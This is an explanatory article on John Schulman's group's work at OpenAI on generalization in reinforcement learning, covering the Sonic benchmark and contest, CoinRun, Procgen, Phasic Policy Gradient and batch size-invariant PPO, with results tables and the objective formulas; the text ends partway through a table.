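# John Schulman's research on generalization in reinforcement learning at OpenAI (2018–2021)

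## Testing agents on levels they have not seen: the Sonic benchmark and contest

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible. Between 2018 and 2021, John Schulman, a research scientist at OpenAI, worked with colleagues there on a weakness of these agents, which often fail in situations only slightly different from the ones they trained in. The group built three test beds to measure this weakness and wrote two papers on training methods, using the last test bed for the experiments in both.

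In 2018 most RL research tested agents on the same games they had trained on, usually Atari 2600 games from the Arcade Learning Environment, so it could not have detected a failure to generalize. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) criticized the field for tending to "train on the test set", and the announcement of OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) added that this practice favours algorithms that memorize well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) still describes the practice as typical. It reports tests on altered Atari games, most of them made easier, in which trained agents' scores fell sharply while human players coped. In Pong, for example, agents tend to track the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, and they play worse once the paddle stops moving.

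The policy is the neural network that maps what the agent sees to probabilities over its actions. The value function is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it turns out than the value function predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

All five works use or modify Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a training method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO became OpenAI's default RL algorithm. The agent plays for a while, then trains on the collected experience several times. These repeated passes can change the policy too much, so PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20 per cent, before the agent collects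 fresh data. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored with random play at 0 and the best result at 1, the method averaged 0.82 with the 20 per cent limit and −0.39 without a limit.

To test whether an agent can handle new levels, researchers split a game's levels, each with its own layout, into training levels, which the agent learns from, and test levels, which they hold back. An agent overfits when it does well on the training levels by relying on features that do not carry over to other levels. The generalization gap is performance on training levels minus performance on test levels. If agent A finishes 95 per cent of its attempts on training levels and 60 per cent on test levels, while agent B finishes 80 and 70 per cent, A has a gap of 35 points and B a gap of 10. B is better at unseen levels, although A would look better from the training levels alone. An agent can also have no gap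 and still play badly, for example by finishing only 20 per cent of its attempts on both sets.

Schulman is the last-listed author on all five works, and other people led them. Alex Nichol led the Sonic benchmark of April 2018, with Vicki Pfau, Christopher Hesse and Oleg Klimov. Karl Cobbe led the next three works. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019), first posted in December 2018, presented the game CoinRun. A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to the 16 games of Procgen Benchmark. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) turned to training methods that September. Jacob Hilton led the final paper, *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021), which modified PPO so that it behaves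 much the same however much data goes into each update.

### The Sonic benchmark

Nichol's team used 58 levels from three Sega games, *Sonic The Hedgehog*, *Sonic The Hedgehog 2* and *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*, in which a cartoon hedgehog runs and jumps through side-scrolling landscapes. Each game is divided into zones, and most zones have two or three acts. Acts in the same zone tend to share scenery and obstacles but differ in layout. To build the test set, the team randomly chose zones with more than one act, then randomly chose one act from each. This produced 11 test levels and left 47 for training.

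An agent therefore sees mostly familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement, a fairly mild kind of novelty. *Gym Retro* (2018), OpenAI's release post for the software that runs the games, called this kind of generalization easier than generalizing from one game to another.

The agent sees the screen and chooses a combination of buttons about 15 times per second, and each of these cycles is a timestep. An episode, roughly one life, ends when Sonic finishes the level, dies, or reaches 4,500 timesteps (about five minutes). Reward depends on distance to the right of the starting point, scaled so that covering the full distance earns 9,000 points on any level. A bonus for finishing starts at 1,000 and shrinks to zero over the 4,500 timesteps, so the maximum total is between 9,000 and 10,000. A little randomness in the timing of button presses makes it harder to succeed by repeating a fixed sequence.

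Rewarding an agent for moving right gives it constant feedback, but that feedback can be misleading. In one act of Labyrinth Zone the route doubles back, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get through the stretch where the score falls and then recovers. Nichol and colleagues trained their RL agents on an adjusted reward that gave credit for getting further right than before in the same episode and did not penalize backtracking, but it still gave the agents no signal for when to turn round. Agents could also earn reward by moving right in unintended ways, and OpenAI showed a PPO agent slipping through the walls of a level to do so.

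Agents can train on the 47 training levels without a time limit. They then get one million timesteps on each test level, about 18 hours of play, and can keep learning throughout. An agent's score on a level is its average reward per episode over all one million timesteps, including early attempts, and its final score is the mean over the 11 test levels.

The Sonic benchmark gives agents limited practice on the test levels. Nichol's team wanted something harder than unlimited practice but easier than zero-shot testing, the stricter procedure of the later CoinRun work, in which the agent plays new levels with no further learning. As a result, a Sonic score combines what the agent carried over from other levels with how fast the algorithm learns a level from scratch. An algorithm that learns quickly enough can do well without using the training levels at all.

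### What the baselines scored

| Method | Prior practice on training levels | Mean score over the test period | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| JERK (scripted) | No | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow | No | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Joint Rainbow | Yes | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| Joint PPO | Yes | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Humans | Two hours | 7,438 | – |

PPO, trained from scratch on each test level, came last, behind JERK (Just Enough Retained Knowledge), a script that has no neural network and does not use the screen image. JERK runs right with occasional random jumps, backs up when its reward stops rising, and replays its best sequences of button presses more and more often. Nichol and colleagues attribute its lead over PPO to perfect memory and an exploration strategy made for the game. The result is awkward for a test of generalization because blind repetition earned a respectable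 score. Rainbow, which estimates the value of each available action and learns repeatedly from stored experience, scored higher than both PPO and JERK.

Joint PPO tested transfer more directly. The team ran 188 copies of the game in parallel, each on one of the 47 training levels, and averaged their updates at every step to train a single policy. They then fine-tuned that policy on each test level, continuing its training with ordinary PPO for the permitted million timesteps. The score rose from 1,489 to 3,128. Only the starting point had changed in the test procedure, so something useful must have carried over from the training levels.

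The evidence that joint training helped Rainbow is much weaker. Joint training raised its average score by only 220 points, and the two versions were level by the end of the test period, at 3,704 with joint training and 3,706 without, so the earlier practice helped at most near the start.

Joint training ran for hundreds of millions of timesteps, and the team tested the policy at intervals. After about 50 million timesteps, the policy kept improving on the training levels but stopped improving on the test levels, even with fine-tuning. Nichol and colleagues interpreted this as the onset of overfitting. Zero-shot scores had flattened after the first few million timesteps. Between those two points, more joint training made the policy a better starting point for learning a new level but hardly improved its play without fine-tuning. Felix Yu, a contestant who wrote about his entry as flyyufelix,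 ran a similar check with his own set-up and saw the benefit stop at around 20 million, so the exact figure probably depends on the details of training.

Overfitting was only part of the problem, because on many training levels the joint PPO agent had never learned to play well, and better generalization alone would not have fixed that. The agent came close to the maximum score on both acts of Emerald Hill Zone but scored only 1,088 on the second act of Sandopolis Zone, and it averaged 5,084 over the whole training set. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge*, a later post introducing CoinRun, overstated the training results when it described the Sonic agents as "great at the training levels" and poor on the test levels without fine-tuning.

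The human figure comes from four people who practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour, while the algorithms had 18 hours on each. The best algorithm reached 42 per cent of the humans' average score, but the difference varied widely by level. Joint PPO beat the humans on the second act of Green Hill Zone, 8,769 to 8,166, but scored only 1,250 to their 7,146 on the first act of Hydrocity Zone.

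### The Retro Contest

OpenAI opened the problem to outsiders on 5 April 2018 with a two-month contest. Entrants could train their algorithms on anything they liked. Each algorithm then had a million timesteps and at most 12 hours of computing time on each unseen level. According to the results post for OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), 923 teams registered and 229 submitted solutions.

During the contest, a public leaderboard ranked entries on five levels that OpenAI had made with a level editor. Contestants could see their scores and videos of their agents on those levels and tune their entries to them, which risked repeating the fault the contest was meant to correct. For the final, the organisers ran the latest submissions of the top ten entrants three times each on 11 new levels made by skilled designers, and the ranking changed only slightly.

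A team named Dharmaraja won with a score of 4,692, 15 per cent higher than the 4,070 of OpenAI's joint PPO baseline. The team used joint PPO with colour images, a slightly larger set of button combinations and an extra reward for reaching new states. Alexandre Borghi came third with 4,430, also using a version of joint PPO, to which he had added training levels from Sonic games for other consoles.

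A team called mistake came second with a score of 4,446 without training on other levels. It tuned Rainbow and started from scratch each time. Its agents began far behind those of the first- and third-place teams but caught up within the test period. The team had tried joint training and found that it made the results worse. OpenAI was pleased to see transfer among the top solutions but surprised that some were simply tuned versions of the baselines. Mistake's result is more serious than that reaction suggests, because it shows that an agent with no previous experience could do well in a contest about generalizing from it, so good scores were not by themselves evidence of generalization.

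Contest scores are not directly comparable with scores from the original report because they come from different levels. The joint PPO baseline scored 3,128 on the report's 11 test levels and 4,070 on the contest's final 11. Dharmaraja's contest score of 4,692 was therefore 622 points above the baseline, not the more than 1,500 obtained by subtracting the report's figure. It also can't be compared directly with the human score of 7,438, which comes from the report's levels.

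### Why progress was hard to measure

In 2018 Schulman called Sonic a perfect benchmark for testing how well algorithms transfer their skills, according to Bourzac's magazine profile *John Schulman, 30*. But in the technical report, Nichol and colleagues warned that mastering a Sonic level involves some memorization, that tricks specific to Sonic might beat general methods, and that the benchmark might not be enough for studying generalization.

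With only 11 test levels, a single level can also change the result. Green Hill Zone alone accounts for about a third of the total improvement that joint training brought to PPO. Without it, joint PPO's lead over plain Rainbow shrinks from 379 points to 173. Luck adds to the uncertainty, because an agent that happens to find a way past a difficult obstacle early will score well for the rest of the test. When flyyufelix repeatedly submitted the same algorithm to the leaderboard, the score varied by as much as 1,000 points in either direction. The final's 33 runs per entrant would have averaged out some of this variation, but the 16-point gap between second and third place means very little.

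The benchmark was also limited by its 47 training levels. If an agent did poorly on the test levels, the method might be at fault, or 47 levels might be too few for any method, and the benchmark offered no good way to tell. Researchers could have investigated this by training on ten or a hundred times as many levels and measuring how the gap between training and test performance changed, but Sega's designers had not made that many. Cobbe and colleagues later wrote in the Procgen paper that agents had struggled to generalize from the few levels available and that "progress was hard to measure". The group had responded by creating CoinRun, which generates its levels by algorithm.

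## Overfitting and the number of training levels: CoinRun and Procgen

CoinRun is a platform game like Sonic but much simpler. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with monsters, saws and pits in between. An episode ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 timesteps. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin, so an agent's score amounts to the percentage of levels it completes.

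Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun to be solvable with existing methods. Their agents played almost perfectly when given enough training levels and enough time, so a low test score suggests that an agent failed to generalize, not that the game is impossible. The level generator builds each level from a random seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. With about four billion seeds, the team could keep the game fixed and vary only the number of training levels.

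### How many levels the agents needed

The main experiment compared nine agents. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth played a new random level in every episode, about two million in total. Each agent trained for 256 million timesteps and then played 10,000 episodes zero-shot on levels from the same generator. The team ran the experiment five times with fresh training sets. It also compared the 15-layer IMPALA-CNN with a smaller network, common in Atari research, that has three convolutional (image-processing) layers.

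| Training levels | Small network, training (%) | Small network, test (%) | IMPALA-CNN, training (%) | IMPALA-CNN, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, twice as many as Sonic had, both networks completed over 99 per cent of the training levels but only two-thirds of the new ones. Even two-thirds is less impressive than it sounds, because a policy that could not see the screen still reached the coin about half the time in a later, harder version of CoinRun.

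The deeper network made no difference with 100 training levels, but with 500 it scored ten points higher on new levels, and with 4,000 the gap between its training and test scores was below two points. The small network's gap also closed between 100 and 16,000 levels, as its test score rose by 21 points and its training score fell by 10. The training score probably fell because so small a network could not learn to handle that many levels in the time available.

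### What reduced overfitting

Supervised learning, in which networks learn from labelled examples, has long used regularization techniques to reduce overfitting. RL researchers rarely used them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest this was because the techniques bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same. The team tried several of them on IMPALA-CNN agents with 500 training levels.

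An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights in the network, clearly narrowed the gap. Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the network's units during training, had a smaller effect and needed twice the training time. Data augmentation and batch normalization each raised test scores. The augmentation covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network using the statistics of the current batch of data.

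Randomness helped more than any of these. In one set of runs, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In another, the team increased PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for making unpredictable choices. The two changes brought similar improvements. Randomness likely helps because an agent whose moves sometimes go astray cannot rely on a memorized route. But these agents trained for 512 million timesteps, twice as long as those with the L2 penalty, so the comparison is not quite even.

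Combining the L2 penalty, data augmentation and batch normalization worked only slightly better than using one of them, so the team thought all three might address similar causes of overfitting. Adding randomness on top of other techniques helped little, and the team could not explain why. A version of IMPALA-CNN with twice as many channels in each layer improved on the original, but the gains diminished beyond that size.

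### Harder games, and why training scores can rise

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the level-count experiment on two other games. In one, RandomMazes, the agent searches for the goal of a maze up to 25 cells wide but sees only the nine-by-nine patch around it. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2 per cent of those mazes but only 87.5 per cent of new ones. In CoinRun, that many levels had almost closed the gap between training and new levels. In RandomMazes, the gap disappeared only at 128,000 mazes. The number of levels an agent needs depends heavily on the game, and probably on the agent's design too. The maze agents had a memory component, and the team wondered whether a different kind of memory would generalize better.

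In CoinRun-Platforms, coins are scattered across a larger level and the agent has to explore to collect them all. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 training levels, the training score dropped to 10.4, as one would expect with more to learn, but it then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels, almost the same as the test score of 15.9.

This rise is unusual, because in supervised learning a larger training set generally lowers the training score. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to an implicit curriculum. Randomly generated levels vary in difficulty, so a large set includes many easy ones. An agent can learn to jump between platforms on an easy level and then use that skill on a hard one, where random play would almost never earn a reward. Extra levels can therefore improve an agent's play on the levels it already had.

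In later work on Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues picked one difficult level from each of eight games and trained PPO only on that level. After 200 million timesteps, its average score was zero in all eight games, although memorizing the single level in each would have been enough.

### Procgen

CoinRun and its variants were too few to support general conclusions about RL. Procgen Benchmark has 16 games, including CoinRun, each with its own level generator. In BigFish the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, in StarPilot it shoots down enemy craft, and in Heist it collects coloured keys in a maze to unlock a gem. All the games use the same 15 actions and small colour images of the same size, so researchers can run one training program on all of them.

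The games have very different scoring systems. To combine them, Cobbe and colleagues use a normalized score:

normalized score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R is the agent's average reward per episode. R_min is the average reward of a policy trained without seeing the screen, and R_max is the highest score achievable in theory or practice. In CoinRun, for example, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, so an agent that averages 7.5 has a normalized score of 0.5. The benchmark score is the mean normalized score across all the games.

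The team repeated the level-count experiment with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of the games, training scores rose with the number of levels, as they had in CoinRun-Platforms. Running this experiment regularly would take too much computation, so the standard test uses 500 training levels, which is near the point where agents begin to generalize. Most later work uses an easy setting meant for researchers with less computing power, which has 200 training levels and 25 million timesteps and takes about three hours on one graphics processor.

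Another experiment presented levels the way Atari games do. Agents always started on the same level and moved to the next in a fixed sequence when they succeeded, while any failure ended the episode. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, and their rising scores looked like progress. When the team then put the levels in random order, the scores collapsed. The agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution". The set-up was harsh, since agents rarely got past the twentieth level and so trained on very few levels, but many Atari results came from a similar set-up.

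Network size mattered as much as it had in CoinRun. Doubling or quadrupling the number of channels in each layer of IMPALA-CNN, which multiplies the number of parameters by about four or sixteen, improved results both on new levels after training on a limited set and on the full range of levels. The small Atari network learned almost nothing. The effect of the algorithm was less predictable. Rainbow had beaten PPO on Sonic when both started from scratch, but on Procgen PPO was much more consistent, and Rainbow was clearly better in only a few games.

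### Small gaps, good agents and fast learners

Researchers report Procgen results as a generalization gap, a score on test levels, or sample efficiency, and the three are easy to confuse. Sample efficiency is how well an agent performs after a given number of timesteps. To measure it on Procgen, researchers train the agent on the full range of levels, so there is no fixed training set to overfit.

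In the CoinRun experiment, agents with a smaller gap between training and test performance sometimes completed fewer new levels. The small network with 16,000 training levels had a gap of 1.7 points and completed 87.6 per cent of new levels, while IMPALA-CNN with 2,000 training levels had a gap of 6.9 points and completed 90.9 per cent. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some of the gaps on Procgen were small only because the agents played badly on both training and test levels.

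Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, gives an example of agents that had not learned enough to overfit. After 8 million timesteps, PPO agents averaged 5.74 points on CoinRun's training levels and 5.72 on its test levels, a gap of almost zero. But the coin is worth 10 points, so the agents missed it on more than four levels in ten. Their normalized test score was 0.14, hardly better than playing blind.

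In Heist, Keshari found a large gap that could also mislead by suggesting partial success on new levels. Agents trained for 25 million timesteps averaged 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on test levels. Random play earned 3.15 on the same test levels, so there was no measurable sign that anything had carried over. Keshari therefore recommends reporting the random-play score next to every gap. Keshari's 8-million-timestep agents were weak by Procgen standards, partly because of the training set-up, but the Heist test score on the easy setting also ended near that of random play in the original Procgen results.

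An agent that meets a new level in every episode has to generalize constantly, so Cobbe and colleagues considered its sample efficiency a reasonable substitute for a direct test of generalization. They warned, however, that well-chosen training settings can make an agent learn faster without helping it generalize from a limited set of levels.

### The 2020 competition

A competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference scored sample efficiency and generalization separately. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021), which Cobbe, Hilton and Schulman co-wrote, reports 545 registered participants. Entrants submitted training code, and the organisers ran it on the 16 public games and four hidden ones. Each agent trained for 8 million timesteps, on 200 levels per game for the generalization ranking and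 on unlimited levels for the sample-efficiency ranking. The organisers trained a new agent for each hidden game, so these games tested whether a training method worked on an unfamiliar game, not whether an agent could move from one game to another.

| Team | Generalization score (rank) | Sample-efficiency score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.608 (1) | 0.768 (1) |
| MSRL | 0.529 (2) | 0.670 (7) |
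| Joao Schapke | 0.445 (8) | 0.734 (2) |
| three_thirds | 0.369 (10) | 0.692 (6) |
| PPO baseline | 0.200 (11) | 0.370 (11) |

Team TRI won both rankings with a version of Phasic Policy Gradient, which the OpenAI group had published a few months earlier. The rankings differed below first place. Three_thirds learned slightly faster than MSRL on unlimited levels but did much worse after training on 200 levels.

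MSRL, the runner-up in generalization, used PPO according to the report's results table and its description of MSRL's entry, although elsewhere the report says the top two teams both used Phasic Policy Gradient. MSRL added an L2 penalty, enlarged the network and tuned the training settings carefully, and its score was more than two and a half times that of the PPO baseline. Much of a new algorithm's apparent advantage on Procgen may therefore come from tuning. MSRL found no benefit from data augmentation, batch normalization or dropout, although all three had helped in CoinRun and TRI found augmentation useful. The value of these techniques evidently depends on the rest of the set-up.

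### How far researchers have solved Procgen

PPO can play at least some of the games almost perfectly, given enough experience. To set R_max for StarPilot and FruitBot, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO for 8 billion timesteps and judged the result very close to optimal. Learning to play well from a few hundred levels and a limited number of timesteps remains difficult.

In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) raised the mean normalized test score of an algorithm similar to PPO from 0.42 to 0.64, training on 200 easy levels. They described this result as matching or exceeding the best methods of the time. They gave the agent the last 16 screen images instead of one, processed them with a network that can detect movement, and doubled the network's width. A smaller version of the same changes did not help PPO,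 possibly because PPO explores too little to supply a larger network with useful new data.

In *Impoola* (2025), Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues averaged each of the final feature maps in IMPALA-CNN into a single number, which makes the agent less sensitive to where objects appear on the screen. Their largest network had 35 per cent fewer parameters than IMPALA-CNN and scored 17 per cent higher on test levels. A contestant in the 2020 competition had already reported that a similar change helped. With PPO, significant differences between training and test scores remain in all 16 games, according to *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

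Researchers still use the benchmark in much the same form. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that a penalty favouring simpler policies improved results in four games on the 500-level test. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the 200 easy levels.

*Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose models that had not trained on Procgen could predict an expert agent's next action from images of its games. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three robot-control models. The robot model OpenVLA did best, matching the expert's action about 27 per cent of the time in CoinRun. GPT-4o matched the expert's action 1 per cent of the time in StarPilot,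 though many of its answers failed only because they were in the wrong format.

These figures are a poor measure of how well the models would play, because a sensible move counts as an error if the expert chose another. In the eight Procgen games that Keshari examined, only 4 to 11 of the 15 actions had distinct effects, so a model could also choose an equivalent button and still be marked wrong. The group left Procgen out of its next benchmark. In *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) judged it less challenging than an alternative based on Minecraft, despite the models' low scores on it.

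Some criticism concerns how researchers calculate Procgen scores. A tester can either draw each action at random from the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. Keshari's agents averaged 5.93 in Miner with the first method and 0.60 with the second, below the 1.17 from random play. Always taking the most likely action can leave an agent repeating the same mistake, and one team in the 2020 competition saw its agents get stuck this way. Keshari found tests on held-out levels in eleven published Procgen codebases. All eleven drew actions at random for agents of this type, but nine did so without an explicit choice in the test code.

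Other critics object to what the benchmark covers. *Building2Building* (2026) points out that the main generalization benchmarks, including Procgen, are mostly video games and robotics tasks, and warns that years of testing on them may have produced methods that suit little else. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that relying purely on procedural generation does not help the field progress. One difficulty is that a new seed changes the layout, scenery and obstacles all at once, so a low test score does not show which change the agent failed to handle.

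The standard test also cannot detect one kind of failure. Training and test levels come from the same generator, so any pattern that holds in all the training levels also holds in the test levels. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to seek the coin and an agent that has learned to reach the right-hand end both score well on new levels. The difference became visible only when other researchers moved the coin.

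## Learning efficiency: Phasic Policy Gradient and batch size-invariance

*Phasic Policy Gradient* and *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* both use Procgen to measure sample efficiency, not the gap between training and test levels. Most runs lasted 100 million timesteps. Both papers build on PPO's training objective.

### PPO's objective

After collecting a batch of experience, PPO adjusts the policy to maximize

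L_clip(θ) = average over t of min[ r_t(θ) × A_t , clip(r_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t ]

r_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

Here θ is the weights of the policy network and t is a timestep in the batch. At timestep t, the agent observed s_t and took action a_t, which has an estimated advantage of A_t. The ratio r_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t) is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. It starts at 1 and rises as the action becomes more likely. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer limit, and ε is usually 0.2.

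Suppose an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30 when the agent took it. Raising that probability increases PPO's objective up to 0.36, where the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the clipped term is constant, so the objective stops increasing. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.24. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when training has moved the policy the wrong way. If a good action's probability has fallen below 0.24, the unclipped term is smaller, so raising the probability still increases the objective.

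PPO also trains the value function, by reducing the squared difference between the function's predictions and targets based on the rewards the agent collected.

### Phasic Policy Gradient

On Procgen, PPO normally uses a single network with one output for the policy and another for the value function. Training the value function to predict future reward helps the network learn image features that the policy can also use. But the policy and value objectives can interfere with each other, and researchers have to decide how much weight to give each. A shared network also more or less forces both to train on the same data the same number of times.

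Separate networks avoid the interference but lose the shared features. Cobbe and colleagues tried separate networks with PPO and concluded that sharing is critical on Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that these agents made no visible progress in many of the games. They attribute this to the policy's own training signal, which is too sparse and noisy for a network to learn much about images from it.

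Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) uses separate policy and value networks but periodically trains the policy network to predict value as well. In the policy phase, the agent plays 256 copies of a game in parallel for 256 timesteps each, which gives a batch of 65,536 timesteps. PPG makes one pass over this batch. It trains the policy network on the clipped objective plus an entropy bonus, and the value network on value targets. It stores the observations and value targets, then collects a new batch with the updated policy. After 32 rounds, the auxiliary phase begins.

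PPG first records the probabilities that the policy gives to each action for every stored observation. It then makes six passes over all the stored data, training the policy network to minimize a joint loss:

L_joint = L_aux + β_clone × average over t of KL[ π_old(· | s_t), π_θ(· | s_t) ]

L_aux = ½ × average over t of ( V_π(s_t) − V_target,t )²

V_π(s_t) is a value prediction from an extra output on the policy network. PPG uses this prediction only to train the network's features. V_target,t is the stored value target. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. π_old is the policy just before the auxiliary phase, so the second term, the cloning term, penalizes changes in how the agent acts. Its weight, β_clone, was 1 in the experiments. The policy network therefore learns features that help predict future reward while its choice of actions stays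 nearly the same. The value network also trains on the stored data during this phase.

### What the PPG experiments found

PPG learned from fewer timesteps than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. The comparison was demanding because the team had already tuned PPO's number of passes and its weight on value training.

PPO worked best with three passes over each batch. When Cobbe and colleagues varied only the number of policy passes in PPG, a single pass was almost always best or close to it. They concluded that PPO benefits from its extra passes because they train the value function, not because they train the policy. More value training did help PPG, with results improving as the team increased the number of auxiliary passes from one and levelling off at around six.

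The extra passes could have helped by giving the policy better features or by making the value network more accurate. On Procgen, better features seem to matter more. PPG did only slightly worse when the team moved the value network's extra training from the auxiliary phase to the policy phase.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried running the auxiliary phase at intervals of between 2 and 32 policy rounds, and found that running it frequently clearly hurt performance. They suspect that each auxiliary phase disturbs the policy a little despite the cloning term.

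Another variant used a single network, which roughly halved the number of parameters. Value training could change the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase. This variant performed almost as well as the two-network version, so separate networks are not essential, provided that value training does not alter the policy's features during the policy phase.

PPG needs less experience than PPO but about 4.4 times as much network computation per timestep, according to the counts of network passes that Hilton and colleagues later gave. The extra computation is worthwhile when experience is hard to collect, but PPG may learn more per timestep without learning more per hour. Cobbe and colleagues expected the largest gains in tasks with image inputs, since agents with simpler inputs often do well without sharing features.

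### Does sharing features help generalization?

Raileanu and Fergus argue that features useful for predicting value can make a policy generalize worse. They compare two levels of the Procgen game Ninja that open with essentially the same scene and the same correct move, but different backgrounds. A PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, and because later rewards count for slightly less, the shorter level has the higher value. In the opening scene, only the background indicates which level is shorter. A network trained to predict value can therefore learn to associate a black background with high value, and a policy that shares its features may depend on such details, which are irrelevant on new levels.

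Raileanu and Fergus's method, IDAAC, uses separate networks and trains the policy network to predict advantages instead of values, which depend more on how much of the level remains. IDAAC also trains the policy's features so that a second network cannot predict from them which of two observations came earlier in an episode. With 200 training levels, it achieved the best Procgen test results at the time. Raileanu and Fergus agree with the PPG paper that a policy network needs an additional training signal, but they reject value prediction for this purpose.

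*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* describes the two positions as an apparent contradiction and offers evidence that partly resolves it. The paper measures what the features of PPO agents encode on Procgen. With separate networks instead of a shared one, the policy's features carried 20 per cent less information about which training level the agent was in, but 37 per cent more about value. The value network's features carried 35 per cent more information about the level. Features can therefore encode more about value and less about particular levels, and the level information is the more likely cause of overfitting. The paper also proves an upper limit on the generalization gap. This limit falls as the number of training levels grows and as the policy's features contain less information about the current level.

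Team TRI won the 2020 competition with PPG, which also suggests that sharing features this way doesn't necessarily harm generalization, though tuning may have contributed to the win.

### The two jobs of PPO's old policy

Hardware memory often limits batch size, so researchers may tune a method with large batches and later have to run it with small ones. Hilton and colleagues call an algorithm batch size-invariant if adjusting its other settings can largely make up for a change in batch size, so that the agent learns about as much from the same total amount of data.

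Ordinary gradient descent is batch size-invariant when batches are small. Two steps on 1,000 examples each have nearly the same effect as one step on 2,000 examples with twice the learning rate. PPO lacks this property because it replaces π_old after every batch. If batches are a quarter of the size, the 20 per cent limit resets four times as often, so the policy can change faster for the same amount of experience.

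Hilton and colleagues noticed that π_old does two separate jobs. It corrects for the fact that a different policy collected the data, which requires the actual behavior policy. It also serves as the reference point for limiting changes, and any recent policy can do that. They call this reference point the proximal policy and give each job its own term in a decoupled objective:

L_decoupled(θ) = average over t of ( π_prox / π_behav ) × min[ r_t(θ) × A_t , clip(r_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t ]

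r_t(θ) = π_θ / π_prox

The formula evaluates all three policies at the same action and observation. Where the clip has no effect, π_prox cancels out and leaves π_θ / π_behav, the usual correction for data from another policy. If the proximal and behavior policies are the same, the formula is ordinary PPO.

The choice of reference point matters when data is old. Suppose the behavior policy gave a good action a probability of 0.20, and a more recent policy gives it 0.30. If PPO uses the behavior policy as its reference point, it stops encouraging the action at 0.24, which the agent has already passed. If it uses the recent policy, the limit is 0.36, so the agent can still learn from the old data.

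To test this, the team held back each batch for a fixed number of iterations before training on it, with each iteration collecting and training on 65,536 timesteps. Treating the data as if a recent policy had collected it made training highly unstable, even with a short delay. Using the behavior policy for both purposes slowed learning. With the decoupled objective, performance hardly fell until the data was about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 timesteps.

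### Keeping results stable across batch sizes

For the proximal policy, Hilton and colleagues use an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) of the policy network's weights. This avoids storing a copy of the network after every update, which would be necessary with another natural choice, the policy from a fixed number of updates ago. They call the resulting methods PPO-EWMA and PPG-EWMA. A decay rate, β_prox, sets how quickly the influence of older versions fades. The average age of the versions, which they call the centre of mass, is 1 / (1 − β_prox) − 1 updates.

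The table shows the adjustments for batches a quarter of the original size, for example when the agent plays 64 copies of a game in parallel instead of 256.

| Setting | 256 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Step size of the Adam optimizer | 0.0005 | 0.00025 |
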